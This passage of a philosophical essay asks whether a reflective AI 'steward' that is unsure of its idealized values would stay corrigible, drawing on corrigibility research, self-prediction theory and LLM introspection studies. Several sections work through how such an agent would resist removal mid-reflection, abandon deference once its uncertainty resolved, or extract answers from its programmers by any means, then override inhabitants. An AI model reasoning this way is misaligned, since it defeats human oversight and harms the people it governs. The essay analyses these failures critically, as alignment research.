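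The harm an error does depends on the kind of error. Suppose the quality of life in the settlements equals the level of welfare multiplied by the level of self-government, and the two share a budget of 1. The best division is half each, which gives 0.25. An agent that slightly overrated welfare and spent 0.55 on it would get 0.2475, or 99% of the best result. An agent that left self-government off its list would spend everything on welfare and get 0. Russell's figure is reasonable if the AI has found everything that matters and weighted it a little wrongly, but if it has missed something, Yudkowsky's fear is reasonable, since a capable optimizer would give up all of what it missed for a small gain elsewhere.

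### When the target is the agent's own idealization

The steward's position is different because it wants to know what it would value after reflection. Other people may have evidence about this, but nobody knows the answer as the humans in the example did. Leaving the decision to the elders might therefore be worth much less than 0.7, perhaps less than a compromise, even before the steward starts to reflect.

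The steward also depends less on other people while it learns. A robot that learns from humans needs them to be alive, and honest enough for their behavior to be informative, at least until it has finished learning. A steward that could simulate its own reflection would need only its starting point and a way to run the procedure. If the inhabitants tried to remove it halfway through, it would have the same reason to resist as the AI, because finishing its reflection and then acting would look better by its own uncertain standards than letting the inhabitants decide.

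A bad learning rule is also a different problem for the steward than for a robot learning human values. If designers give the robot a rule that leads it away from human values, the result is an error because those values don't depend on what the robot concludes. If idealizing subjectivism is true, the steward has no comparable standard outside its idealization. It could still run the wrong procedure or run the right one badly, but if it correctly ran the procedure that defines its idealized values, it could not be mistaken about them.

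So the steward could give up its restraint at that point without losing anything by its own standards, even though the inhabitants could lose a great deal. The steward had listened to them because their objections were evidence about what it would come to value, and it would no longer need that evidence. It could be right about its idealized values and still close every school against every inhabitant's wishes.

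### Answers that are cheap and answers that are out of reach

In the waiting model, with m = 1 and s = 3, the steward gained 0.76 by reflecting before it decided whether to close the schools. Suppose each year of delay subtracts 0.02 from that gain. Thirty years of reflection would subtract 0.6, so the steward should wait, but forty years would subtract 0.8, so it should close the schools at once.

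If reflection took only a day, the steward should certainly wait that long, but no longer. There would be a 63% chance that it closed the schools the next morning. When reflection takes very little time or effort, an agent has an overwhelming reason not to act before reflecting, but its restraint lasts only until it finishes reflecting.

But growing capability can make restraint last longer at first. A steward facing forty years of reflection would act at once if it didn't expect its abilities to improve. If it expected to be able to do the same reflection in an afternoon ten years from now, it would lose only about 0.2 by waiting, so it should leave the schools open for those ten years. This assumes that an agent could predict its own reflection that quickly, which it may never be able to do.

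The restraint might also end without much warning. The gain from waiting shrinks gradually as the steward learns, but the steward can only wait or act. With a cost of 0.05, it would leave the schools alone until s fell below about 0.85, and then close them. Someone watching only its behavior would see no change until it closed the schools.

At the other extreme, reflection might never resolve any of the uncertainty. The steward would then act on the average of the possibilities, like the agent whose utility function depended on a coin in a destroyed box. In the hedging example, having the schools teach both languages was worth 6 on average, so the steward should start doing that immediately.

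This plan is moderate, so the steward is still hedging. But it would resist interference as firmly as an agent that had always been certain the plan was worth 6. Leaving the choice to other people would score higher on average only if the steward expected them to choose better than it could, using knowledge it could not get from them.

Waiting therefore makes sense only while an agent has uncertainty that it can resolve but hasn't yet. As the agent becomes more capable, it runs out of this kind of uncertainty by answering the questions that have answers, and it may also learn that the remaining questions are beyond its reach.

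### Caution that comes from settled values

An agent that had finished learning about its values could still be cautious because it was unsure of the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew a human's utility function exactly might need an off switch, since the human might know that the robot's plan would end in disaster for a reason it had missed. But this caution would also disappear once the agent had learned enough of the facts.

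Caution could last longer if the agent's idealized values supported it, for example by including respect for the inhabitants' choices. Suppose that, by the steward's own values, closing the schools would add 10 in welfare but overriding the inhabitants' refusal would be a loss of 15. The steward would then leave the schools open as long as the inhabitants refused, and close them if they changed their minds.

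Several recent proposals try to build something like this into AI systems, usually to make them corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) divides the agent's utility into five parts, in order of priority: deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in a lower part can make up for a loss in a higher one. For instance, if everything below deference could add at most 10 points and disobeying always lowered the deference score by at least 1 point, multiplying the deference score by 11 would be enough. Such an agent would not need to be unsure of anything to accept a shutdown.

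Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use both approaches in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They show that a robot helping a human who sometimes makes mistakes will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility function. For shutdown, they rely instead on a strict ranking in which obeying her command to shut down matters infinitely more than the task. Without that command, the robot continues its task. Learning more about what she wants from the task could reduce the robot's uncertainty but would not change this ranking.

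In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), an agent's only goal is to keep a particular person able to correct it. Before leaving a nail out, for example, the agent checks that it can put the nail back if the person turns out to want it there. This caution about irreversible acts doesn't come from doubt about what the agent should value. It protects the person's control, but not necessarily anyone else's interests. If the steward's superior wanted the schools closed, a steward built this way would close them.

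These designs avoid the problem of fully updated deference by making deference part of the goal. That might be enough for an agent like Clippy, whose goal sits in a fixed place in its architecture. But a steward whose values depend on reflection could ask whether its deference would survive that reflection, as it asked about its fondness for old festivals. If it concluded that it had deferred only out of habit, or because its makers had trained it to, its idealized values might not include deference. Giving the steward this value today wouldn't guarantee that its idealized values included it, unless the change also determined the outcome of its reflection.

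A capable agent might also choose to accept correction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a superintelligent agent could endorse limits on its own power because human trust and legitimate institutions help it govern well. The paper leaves open whether this is a new solution or the alignment problem restated, since the agent would need the right values to begin with. This motive also seems fragile, because an agent that accepted correction only to govern well might stop if it could govern equally well without anyone's trust. An agent that valued people's self-government for its own sake would be more dependable, but nothing guarantees that reflection would lead an agent to that value.

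### The hard problem of corrigibility

Another possibility is self-doubt that learning doesn't remove. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished system that may contain errors they need to fix. If the agent calculated that a drastic act would be extremely valuable, it would take this as a reason to check with them. If it calculated that their correction would do no good, it would suspect that calculation too.

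Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this restraint. An agent that is unsure of its utility function averages over the possibilities and pursues the best plan. If it believes that the programmers' minds contain the answer, a sufficiently advanced agent might take the programmers apart to study them, update on what it found, and then carry out its plan. Under Arbital's proposal, the agent would treat its whole formula for learning from people as possibly wrong, in a sense that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

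It is hard to say what this would mean. Suppose the AI from the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that its learning rule is faulty, and that acting on a faulty rule would score −5. Once the AI had learned all it could, acting would be worth 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × (−5), or about 0.39. The humans would score 0.7, so the AI should defer to them. But if the AI could test the rule, it would do better to test it first. If the rule passed, the doubt would be gone, and acting would be worth 0.99 again. If the AI also doubted the test, the same question would arise about whether it could check the test.

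The AI would go on deferring if it could never test the rule and the 10% never changed. In his December 2025 essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen says it is easy to write a toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs, but that building one into a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement. The agent would have to become confident about most things while never becoming confident in some parts of its own reasoning. Gillen compares the agent to someone who follows moral rules because they don't trust their own case-by-case calculations of what would be best. If they came to trust those calculations completely, they would have no reason to keep following the rules.

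A commenter on Arbital's page suggests giving a high prior probability to utility functions that reward only a small target and heavily penalize everything else. This would make an uncertain agent careful. If missing the right target scored −10 in the three-function example, pursuing U₁ straight away would score about −6.3 on average. But finding the target would also become far more valuable, so the agent would have even more reason to get the information out of its programmers by any means it could, and once it had the answer, it would no longer need to be careful.

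A puzzle called Death in Damascus is closer to the structure such self-doubt would need. A man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, who predicts people very well, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. As soon as he settles on Aleppo, he has evidence that he should have stayed. A corrigible agent might reason in a similar way about its own conclusions. If it had worked out what to value and its programmers still wanted to stop it, it would treat the fact that it had reached that conclusion itself as evidence against it, and shutting down might be its only safe choice. But decision theories disagree about what the man should do, and it isn't clear that any of their answers could be built into an agent.

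In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) describes a more modest way for self-doubt to affect what an agent does. In one case, an agent correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but can't point to a mistake. The agent might have reason to drop its conclusion, since such warnings are usually right and it can't tell when they aren't.

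Agolli replies that an evaluator's general record doesn't show how reliable it is in the cases where the agent still disagrees. For instance, an evaluator could be right about 90 of an agent's 100 conclusions. The agent might accept most of its warnings but reject 15, including all ten that were mistaken. Always obeying the evaluator would correct five of the agent's errors but make it abandon ten sound conclusions. But another agent might reject warnings because it had missed the mistakes that the evaluator noticed. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the agent or the evaluator is wrong.

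Agolli concludes that a warning can justify further checks or a delay without requiring the agent to give up its belief. The steward could follow this advice even after computing its idealized values. If it was confident that it valued only welfare, but its conclusion resembled others that had turned out to be wrong, it could keep the conclusion and still leave the schools open while it checked. But if it could do all the checking itself in an afternoon, the delay would protect the schools only for that afternoon. They would be safe for longer if the inhabitants had to do the checking, which might take years, but the steward would need a reason to believe they could find a mistake that it could not.

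## Can an agent work out where its own reflection would lead?

If the steward's reflection would take a thousand years, the steward will probably have to act before finishing it, unless it can predict the result or run the reflection much faster. Computer scientists have proved that no method can predict every agent's decisions within the number of computational steps the agents themselves would take. An agent that keeps getting faster might still finish its reflection in time, because it can run the same steps in fewer seconds.

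### Why there is no general shortcut

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd models a decision maker as a computer program that receives a yes-or-no question and then answers yes, answers no, or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Lloyd shows that a method that could always predict whether a decider would answer, and what the answer would be, would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. Therefore, no general method could determine in advance, for every reflective agent, whether its reflection would ever reach a conclusion.

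Real agents have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit. If a decider hasn't answered by then, that counts as a no. Anyone can predict such a decider by running a copy of it until the limit. Lloyd uses a diagonal argument that goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to find out whether a general method could always make the prediction within the limit. Every decider and every question gets a number, and all the answers go in a table. Suppose a predictor could work out any entry within the time limit. Someone could then use it to build a contrarian decider. On question 1, the contrarian would use the predictor to find decider 1's answer and give the opposite. It would do the same with decider 2 on question 2, and so on.

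| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | No | No | **Yes** |
| Contrarian | No | Yes | No |

The contrarian gives a different answer from each decider in the table on at least one question, so it can't be in the table. But it does little more than run the predictor and reverse the output, so it finishes within the limit and must be in the table. For example, if it were decider 50, its answer to question 50 would have to be the opposite of itself. This contradiction means the predictor can't exist.

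A slower predictor avoids the contradiction. If it needed ten times the limit, a contrarian that used it would run out of time before answering. That would count as a no, and the predictor could correctly report it. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that if the limit is T steps, a number of steps proportional to T² is enough to compute the diagonal entries.

Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", but the argument proves something weaker. It shows that a predictor that works for every decider must sometimes be slow, and the steward's question may not be one of the slow cases. For any single yes-or-no question, such as whether the steward would value tradition, some program gives the right answer in one step, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct. The steward still has to work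 out which program is correct, and the theorem doesn't measure how hard that is.

Lloyd gives an everyday example of a shortcut. For years he would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that he might order anything, while his wife knew he would have the half plate of chile rellenos. She did not need to simulate his deliberation because she remembered his previous lunches. Similarly, if the steward had records of how other stewards' views had changed over centuries of reflection, it might predict how its own views would change.

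Lloyd also allows for imperfect predictors: every algorithm must fail sometimes, but better ones can fail less often. An imperfect forecast may be all the steward needs. In the waiting model, with m = 1 and s = 3, full reflection gained 0.76 before subtracting the loss from waiting. A quick forecast that resolved 80% of the variance in u would gain 0.64. Full reflection could then gain at most about 0.54 more, and only if the forecast had left the steward exactly undecided about closing the schools. Waiting thirty years for full reflection would lose 0.6, so the steward should act on the forecast.

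### Fixed and moving targets

Lloyd grants that a computer simulating someone's brain faster than real time could reach a decision before the person did. An agent that becomes faster could simulate its earlier self in the same way. Suppose the steward's reflection, starting from its current state, takes 10²⁰ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, this takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If the steward later becomes a thousand times faster, it can load a saved copy of its earlier self and run the same reflection in 100 seconds. It still performs every operation, so it has not found a shortcut in Lloyd's sense. But what the earlier steward would have concluded stays the same as the steward becomes more capable, so it can eventually compute that conclusion.

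The steward may instead want to know what it would conclude if it reflected with all the abilities it has now. That reflection changes whenever the steward improves. After the upgrade, the steward could consider more arguments, simulate more lives in the settlements and check its reasoning more thoroughly. If this fuller reflection took 10²³ operations, the faster steward would need 100,000 seconds, as long as before. The wait would fall to about 17 minutes if the number of operations had grown only tenfold, and rise to more than three years if it had grown a millionfold.

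The idealization procedure determines what an agent has to predict. If the procedure is a thousand years of reflection by a copy of today's steward, with a specified library, what the agent has to predict stays the same as it becomes more capable. But if the procedure is to reflect as well as the agent can, each gain in capability also changes what it has to predict, and it might keep growing forever without being able to predict the result.

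Even so, the steward might learn a good deal about where further reflection would lead. Suppose the next, fuller reflection has a 10% chance of reversing its verdict on tradition, and that chance halves with each reflection after that. The chance of any further reversal is then below 20%, so the steward could be at least 80% confident that its present verdict would last. If the chance stayed at 10%, the verdict ten reflections later would agree with the present one only about 55% of the time.

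Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, ran a small experiment on whether repeated self-revision settles down. Six language models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, and each decided when to stop. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs and once went on for 101 revisions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the stated values throughout. However, Stroganov measured the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior. A model's decision to stop also doesn't show that a more capable reviser would have found nothing to change.

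Forecasting where an agent's reflection will lead can change where it leads. If the steward reads that it will end up valuing only welfare, it might look harder for arguments in favor of tradition. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) links this kind of self-reference to the halting problem. If an agent tries to defy every prediction it is given about itself, either nobody can give it a correct one or it can't always succeed.

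A less contrary agent can still read an accurate forecast if the forecast is a probability. Suppose that a steward told it has probability p of coming to value tradition will actually do so with probability 0.8 − 0.5p. If it reads 0%, the true figure becomes 80%, and if it reads 80%, the true figure becomes 40%. But a forecast of about 53% remains accurate after the steward reads it. At least one such forecast exists as long as the steward's response varies smoothly with the forecast, though the steward would learn almost nothing from reading 53%. It could learn more from a sealed copy that reflected without seeing any forecast, because no forecast could change where the copy's reflection led.

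### Trusting a more capable successor

The steward might prefer to build a successor that reflects better than it can, and ask the successor what it concluded. Researchers at MIRI call reasoning about a more intelligent successor "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He observed that an author can't work out exactly what a much smarter character would do. Similarly, anyone who could predict all of a chess champion's moves could play as well as the champion.

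A weak player can predict that the champion will win just by knowing what the champion is trying to do and how good it is at doing it. The steward has a harder problem because it wants to predict what the successor would conclude. It can know that the successor reflects extremely well and still not know whether the successor would value tradition.

The steward could run its successor and read the answer, but it would need grounds for thinking that the successor had reasoned correctly. If it insisted on a mathematical proof, it would face what MIRI researchers call the Löbian obstacle. Suppose that the steward and its successor both accept only what they can prove in a formal system F, which includes ordinary arithmetic. To accept the successor's results without checking each one, the steward would have to prove in F, for every statement P, that if F proves P, then P is true.

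Löb's theorem makes this impossible for a consistent system. Whenever F proves "if F proves P, then P", it also proves P. If F proved this conditional for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The steward could still trust a successor that used a weaker system, since F might be strong enough to prove that the weaker system proves only truths. But that successor could trust only a successor with an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

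An agent that can act on good evidence does not need such a proof. Later work at MIRI produced an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them and gradually learns to trust its own future estimates. People trust calculators because of their record, and the steward could test its successor's arithmetic and weather forecasts in the same way. But the steward has no list of correct answers about its own idealized values. At best, it could check the successor's answers against the results of shorter reflections that it had completed itself.

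Running a saved copy of an earlier self requires less trust. The steward would have to be sure that its hardware ran the copy faithfully, but it would not have to judge the reasoning of a more capable mind.

### Does deliberation rule out self-prediction?

Some philosophers see an obstacle that more computing power would not remove. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that an agent can't rationally assign probabilities to its own options while it is deciding among them. Philosophers call this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, other people can still assign those probabilities, and so can the agent before or after it deliberates.

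As Alan Hájek reconstructs it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Levi's argument is that a principle of choice, such as maximizing expected value, is useful only if it can rule out something the agent might otherwise do. Suppose the steward assigns probabilities to closing the schools and to leaving them open. Levi thought that it would then have to be certain of choosing rationally. If leaving them open were the only rational choice, the steward would be certain that it would not close them. Levi held that an act the agent is certain it won't perform is not one of its options, so the principle would have nothing left to rule out.

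Hájek replies that a rational agent can doubt its own rationality. Even if it is sure that it will choose rationally, it may not yet know which choice is rational, and it deliberates to find out. It can also be sure that it won't do something and still be able to do it, as a diner who has settled on red wine could still order white. The second point seems to me decisive for the steward, whose ignorance is often logical uncertainty of this sort.

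Hájek adds that a ban on these probabilities would also rule out probabilities about other things. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, where his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the ban, he could have no probability for her worrying while he deliberated. Similarly, a steward deciding about the schools could have no opinion about how likely the dialects were to survive.

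In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price think such gaps are harmless. A challenged tennis point has no settled result until the review ends, and a detective who has just found new evidence may have no settled opinion about the butler until she has thought it over. They give this answer to both Hájek and Włodek Rabinowicz, who had raised the same worry. They acknowledge that an agent could keep a record of its earlier probabilities, or carry a phone that predicted its choice. Whether such records or predictions count as the agent's own beliefs depends on what one means by "agent" and "belief".

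James Joyce seems to reject the thesis because he lets agents have beliefs about their own acts while they are deciding. But he counts intentions as a kind of belief, and he agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) concludes that his disagreement with the thesis comes down to how he uses words such as "intention" and "prediction".

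According to Liu and Price, what remains of the thesis is an idea they take from Richard Moran. Someone who wonders whether they believe it will rain normally looks at the sky, not at their own psychology. Likewise, people normally answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a bed and breakfast host who asks a guest whether they will have toast today and whether they expect to order it tomorrow. The guest decides about today and predicts tomorrow's order. If the host asked whether the guest expected to order toast today, that would in effect be asking for the decision again.

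Since Moran's account covers beliefs as well as acts, it plausibly covers values too. A steward asking itself whether it values tradition would ordinarily think about tradition, and while it did so it could not settle the matter by studying itself as an outside observer would. But asking what it would value after a thousand years of reflection is more like predicting what it will choose tomorrow, and even Spohn and Levi's thesis allows the steward to forecast that. The two questions would become the same only if its present deliberation were the last stage of its idealization, or if it treated the forecast as settling what it values now. The second condition depends on whether a correct forecast has any authority over the steward.

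The reason behind a forecast may matter as well. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) observes that philosophers have concentrated on characters like Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review despite having strong reason to, and turns instead to people who predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. The steward might likewise predict that it would give up tradition because it expected to find a good argument against it, or because it expected centuries of study to make it narrow and impatient. The predicted conclusion would be the same, but the second prediction would be a reason to distrust the reflection.

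### How well language models predict themselves

Researchers can test a language model's self-prediction directly by asking what it would answer and then having it answer. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same responses, and the researchers took this as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders lack.

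*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and describes a rival explanation, that a model is better at predicting models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-prediction on a larger scale, with twelve models and nine sets of behavioral tests. In one test, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates would be 1 if the predictions tracked the rates perfectly and 0 if they didn't track them at all.

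| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
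| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models did about as well when the question wasn't about them. The best guide to a model's behavior was how other models behaved. Frontier models' reports about themselves were not significantly more accurate than those of smaller models. On this evidence, a model's account of what it would do mostly reflects what it knows about AI assistants in general.

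Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's kind of training. It raised the accuracy with which Llama-3.3-70B predicted its answers to single prompts from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its predictions of its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the computation that produces an answer already contains information about that answer, whereas a tendency across many situations doesn't appear in any single computation. When they trained models on records of their own tendencies, the training also changed those tendencies. Llama's behavior changed the most, and its self-descriptions afterwards partly matched its earlier behavior. Another round of measurement and training could correct the descriptions but might change the behavior again.

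*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the steward's question because it compares models' forecasts with the views they reached by reasoning. The researchers generated 750 two-option ethical dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three AI judges disagreed most clearly. They had each model reason through a dilemma step by step ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave each option. They also asked the model, without letting it reason first, for its immediate answer and for a forecast of what it would conclude after reasoning.

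The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For example, if a model gave an option 80% after reasoning, a forecast of 70% would have a divergence of 0.03 and an immediate answer of 50% a divergence of 0.19. GPT-5.2's forecasts were on average much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. Across the full set of tasks, which also included predicting single words, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

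The model may have forecast its conclusion partly by thinking better about the dilemma, rather than by knowing something about itself. Moran's account would lead us to expect this. When Naphade and colleagues looked inside another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a forecast spread its attention more widely across the text of the dilemma, and they conjecture that this led to a more careful analysis. The steward could still use a forecast made this way, since it would be just as accurate.

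Forecasting a reasoned answer is also easy when reasoning seldom changes the first one. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models with their reasoning switched on and off. The verdict changed in 1% of cases for the two most stable models and in 9% for the least stable. A model that forecast its immediate verdict would therefore have been right at least 91% of the time. But the reasoning was brief, averaging 33 tokens (words or parts of words) per question for one model and 2,639 for another. Reasoning made more difference on factual questions about future events. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model forced to skip its reasoning gave its usual answer on 67% of questions.

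Outside observers can sometimes take a shortcut too. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a trained forecaster that reads one record of a model's reasoning and estimates in a single pass, without rerunning the reasoning, how likely the model is to give the same answer again. This is consistent with Lloyd's theorem because the forecaster only estimates a probability and need not be right every time.

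None of these experiments involved even a week of reflection. No one appears to have published a comparison between a model's forecasts and the views it reached after long deliberation. A researcher could make one by recording a forecast, hiding it from several copies of the model, and letting the copies deliberate for weeks, each reading the same books in a different order. Disagreement among the copies would limit how accurate any forecast could be. If 70% of them came to value tradition, even the best possible forecast would be right about a randomly chosen copy only 70% of the time.

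## Would a computed result tell the agent what to value?

Suppose prediction is no longer a problem. The steward has run a copy of itself through a thousand years of reflection, confirmed that the hardware worked, and found that the copy came to value only welfare and would close the schools. The steward can still ask why this result should settle what it values, and running the same reflection again wouldn't answer that question.

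Carlsmith raises the question with a character he calls galaxy Joe, a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is "kind of like happiness", compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see for himself. Galaxy Joe warns that this would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or has turned into a kind of paperclip maximizer that started out as Carlsmith.

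Carlsmith can't understand the advice, which complicates the case because people often have good reason to trust experts they can't follow. Another of his cases avoids this complication. A novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but it regularly turns its readers into egoists. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Afterwards he would say that the book had opened his eyes, but now he suspects that it would brainwash him. He doubts whether reading the novel belongs in his idealization procedure, since he already knows what it would do to him.

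One could try to distinguish persuasion from brainwashing by asking whether the process would have worked with any message. An orator who could convince a crowd of anything would fail this test. But so would childhood, since people who grew up in a different town would have become attached to that one, and most people don't think they were brainwashed into loving their home. The novel might pass, because it may work only as a case for egoism. Anyone can check an orator's claim that two plus two is five by doing the sum. But if idealizing subjectivism is true, nobody can check the egoist's values this way, because the only standard is what the right procedure would produce. The steward therefore has to know which procedure is right.

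### Giving the agent all the facts

Perhaps one procedure is right whatever the agent's own attitudes are. The best candidate is to give the agent full information. Once it had every fact, any remaining decision would be its own. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this, but points out how much the procedure would change the agent. Few people deciding whether to put down an old dog would want to consult a galaxy-sized mind that had once been a dog. If that mind has no authority over the dog, a subjectivist has to explain why galaxy Joe has any over Joe.

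The facts may also leave too much undecided. If Hume was right that an agent can't work out which ends to pursue from some of the facts, it can't do so from all of them either. A fully informed steward would still have to weigh a simple principle against a strong reaction to a particular case. Preferring simpler theories often helps physicists find the truth, but on this view there is no independent truth about value to find, so the steward couldn't justify preferring simple principles in the same way. Requiring the idealized steward to be calm or empathetic would narrow the possible results, but each requirement is a value judgment that needs its own defense.

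Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies to a more radical challenge from the philosopher David Enoch, who asked why a subjectivist should idealize at all. Enoch compares idealizing to replacing a watch's weak battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery would be no improvement. Likewise, if an agent's attitudes make things valuable, it is hard to see why attitudes formed in better conditions should count for more, unless they track a value that exists independently of them. A subjectivist could say that idealizing gives more plausible answers, but Enoch thinks this is just an ad hoc fix.

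Sobel answers that idealization does track something independent, namely what the options would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester can have them cleanse their palate between flavors, keep them equally hungry and vary the order. These steps make sure that the person is responding to the ice cream itself and not to a leftover taste, their hunger or the order. The tester doesn't need any view about which flavor should win. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture is a desire for the option as the person imagines it, not as it is. Enoch responded to this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

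Sobel writes about a person's own well-being, though he thinks the argument extends to reasons for action. His rationale seems to answer part of what the steward wants to know. The steward may be reluctant to close the schools because it has a mistaken picture of life without the dialects, and a few years in a town that has already lost its dialect would correct that picture. But once a copy has an accurate picture of both futures, centuries of further argument might change its mind without making the picture any more accurate. Sobel's rationale doesn't show that such a change should count. It also gives the altruist no reason to read the novel, unless the novel would teach him something about what the options are like.

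### Is there one standpoint that takes in every life?

The rationale also requires an advisor who can form an accurate picture of every option. Sobel recalls that he and three other philosophers, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb, published papers between 1988 and 1995 doubting that such an advisor could exist. In Sobel's own example, an advisor who had already kissed many people could no longer find out what another possible first kiss would be like.

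Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, illustrates her version with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, one has to be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to accounts that require the advisor to know everything about the options. They might not apply to an account that required only what the person was capable of knowing, though that requirement would keep expanding for an agent that kept growing more capable.

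In a 1994 paper, Sobel considered an advisor who lives each possible life, forgets it before starting the next, and finally remembers them all. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, sets out his objections. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the advisor insane. After experiencing near-perfection, the advisor might judge that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. An agent also has different idealized selves at different times, and they may give conflicting advice.

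Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, adds Loeb's more practical worry that learning enough would take many lifetimes. Gwern replies that such problems for humans needn't be problems for a powerful enough agent. This seems right about time and memory, since a capable steward could have a thousand copies of itself each live a different life. But it would then have a thousand standpoints, and more computing power would only increase that number.

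The post that crazy88 co-wrote suggests letting many simulated selves, none of whom would have to live every life, form a parliament in which they vote and trade with one another. The post presents this as a way to find out roughly what someone values, not as a definition, which would have to give a clear answer in every case. But if the steward's values are whatever the right procedure would produce, the parliament can't estimate them until something determines which procedure is right.

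### Letting the agent's own attitudes decide

Rosati also objected, as Norlin describes, that what is good for a person has to connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what her advisor wants. For example, her advisor must be able to empathize with her friends to understand fully how her tactless remarks hurt them. If she has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

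This suggests using the procedure that the agent itself now trusts or wants to undergo. The agent's ideals could help identify that procedure, even if they conflict with its other desires. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivation. The steward might want to be a patient ruler who listens to everyone, and could choose a procedure that would make it one.

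However, the steward may be as divided about procedures as it is about tradition. Telling it to use the procedure it favors would then be like telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to settle the matter by voting. Carlsmith also asks why attitudes about procedures should outrank other attitudes. In one of his cases, Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people would have the idealized Harriet give up the cruel desire and keep the wish, but both are desires, and one being about the other doesn't explain why it should take priority.

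The steward's trust in a procedure could also be a mistake. Suppose it trusts a certain course of moral theory and then learns that the course would make it stop caring about tradition. It might accept the result or take it as a reason to trust the course less. If its present attitudes about procedures settled the matter, it could not be right to trust the course less. Some people would also choose procedures that fixed their beliefs before they had learned very much. A natural objection is that they wouldn't choose these procedures if they were better informed.

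That objection is circular because it appeals to the agent's idealized attitudes. The right procedure would be the one the agent would choose after going through the right procedure. A subjectivist could instead accept any procedure that endorses itself, meaning that an agent who had gone through it would choose it again. But far too many procedures would pass this test. If moral theory led the steward to value only welfare, it would probably be glad to have studied moral theory, since doing so had led it to promote welfare. If life in the settlements led it to love tradition, it would be glad to have lived there. Even a procedure that rewired it to value paperclips could pass, because the rewired steward would believe the operation had shown it what matters.

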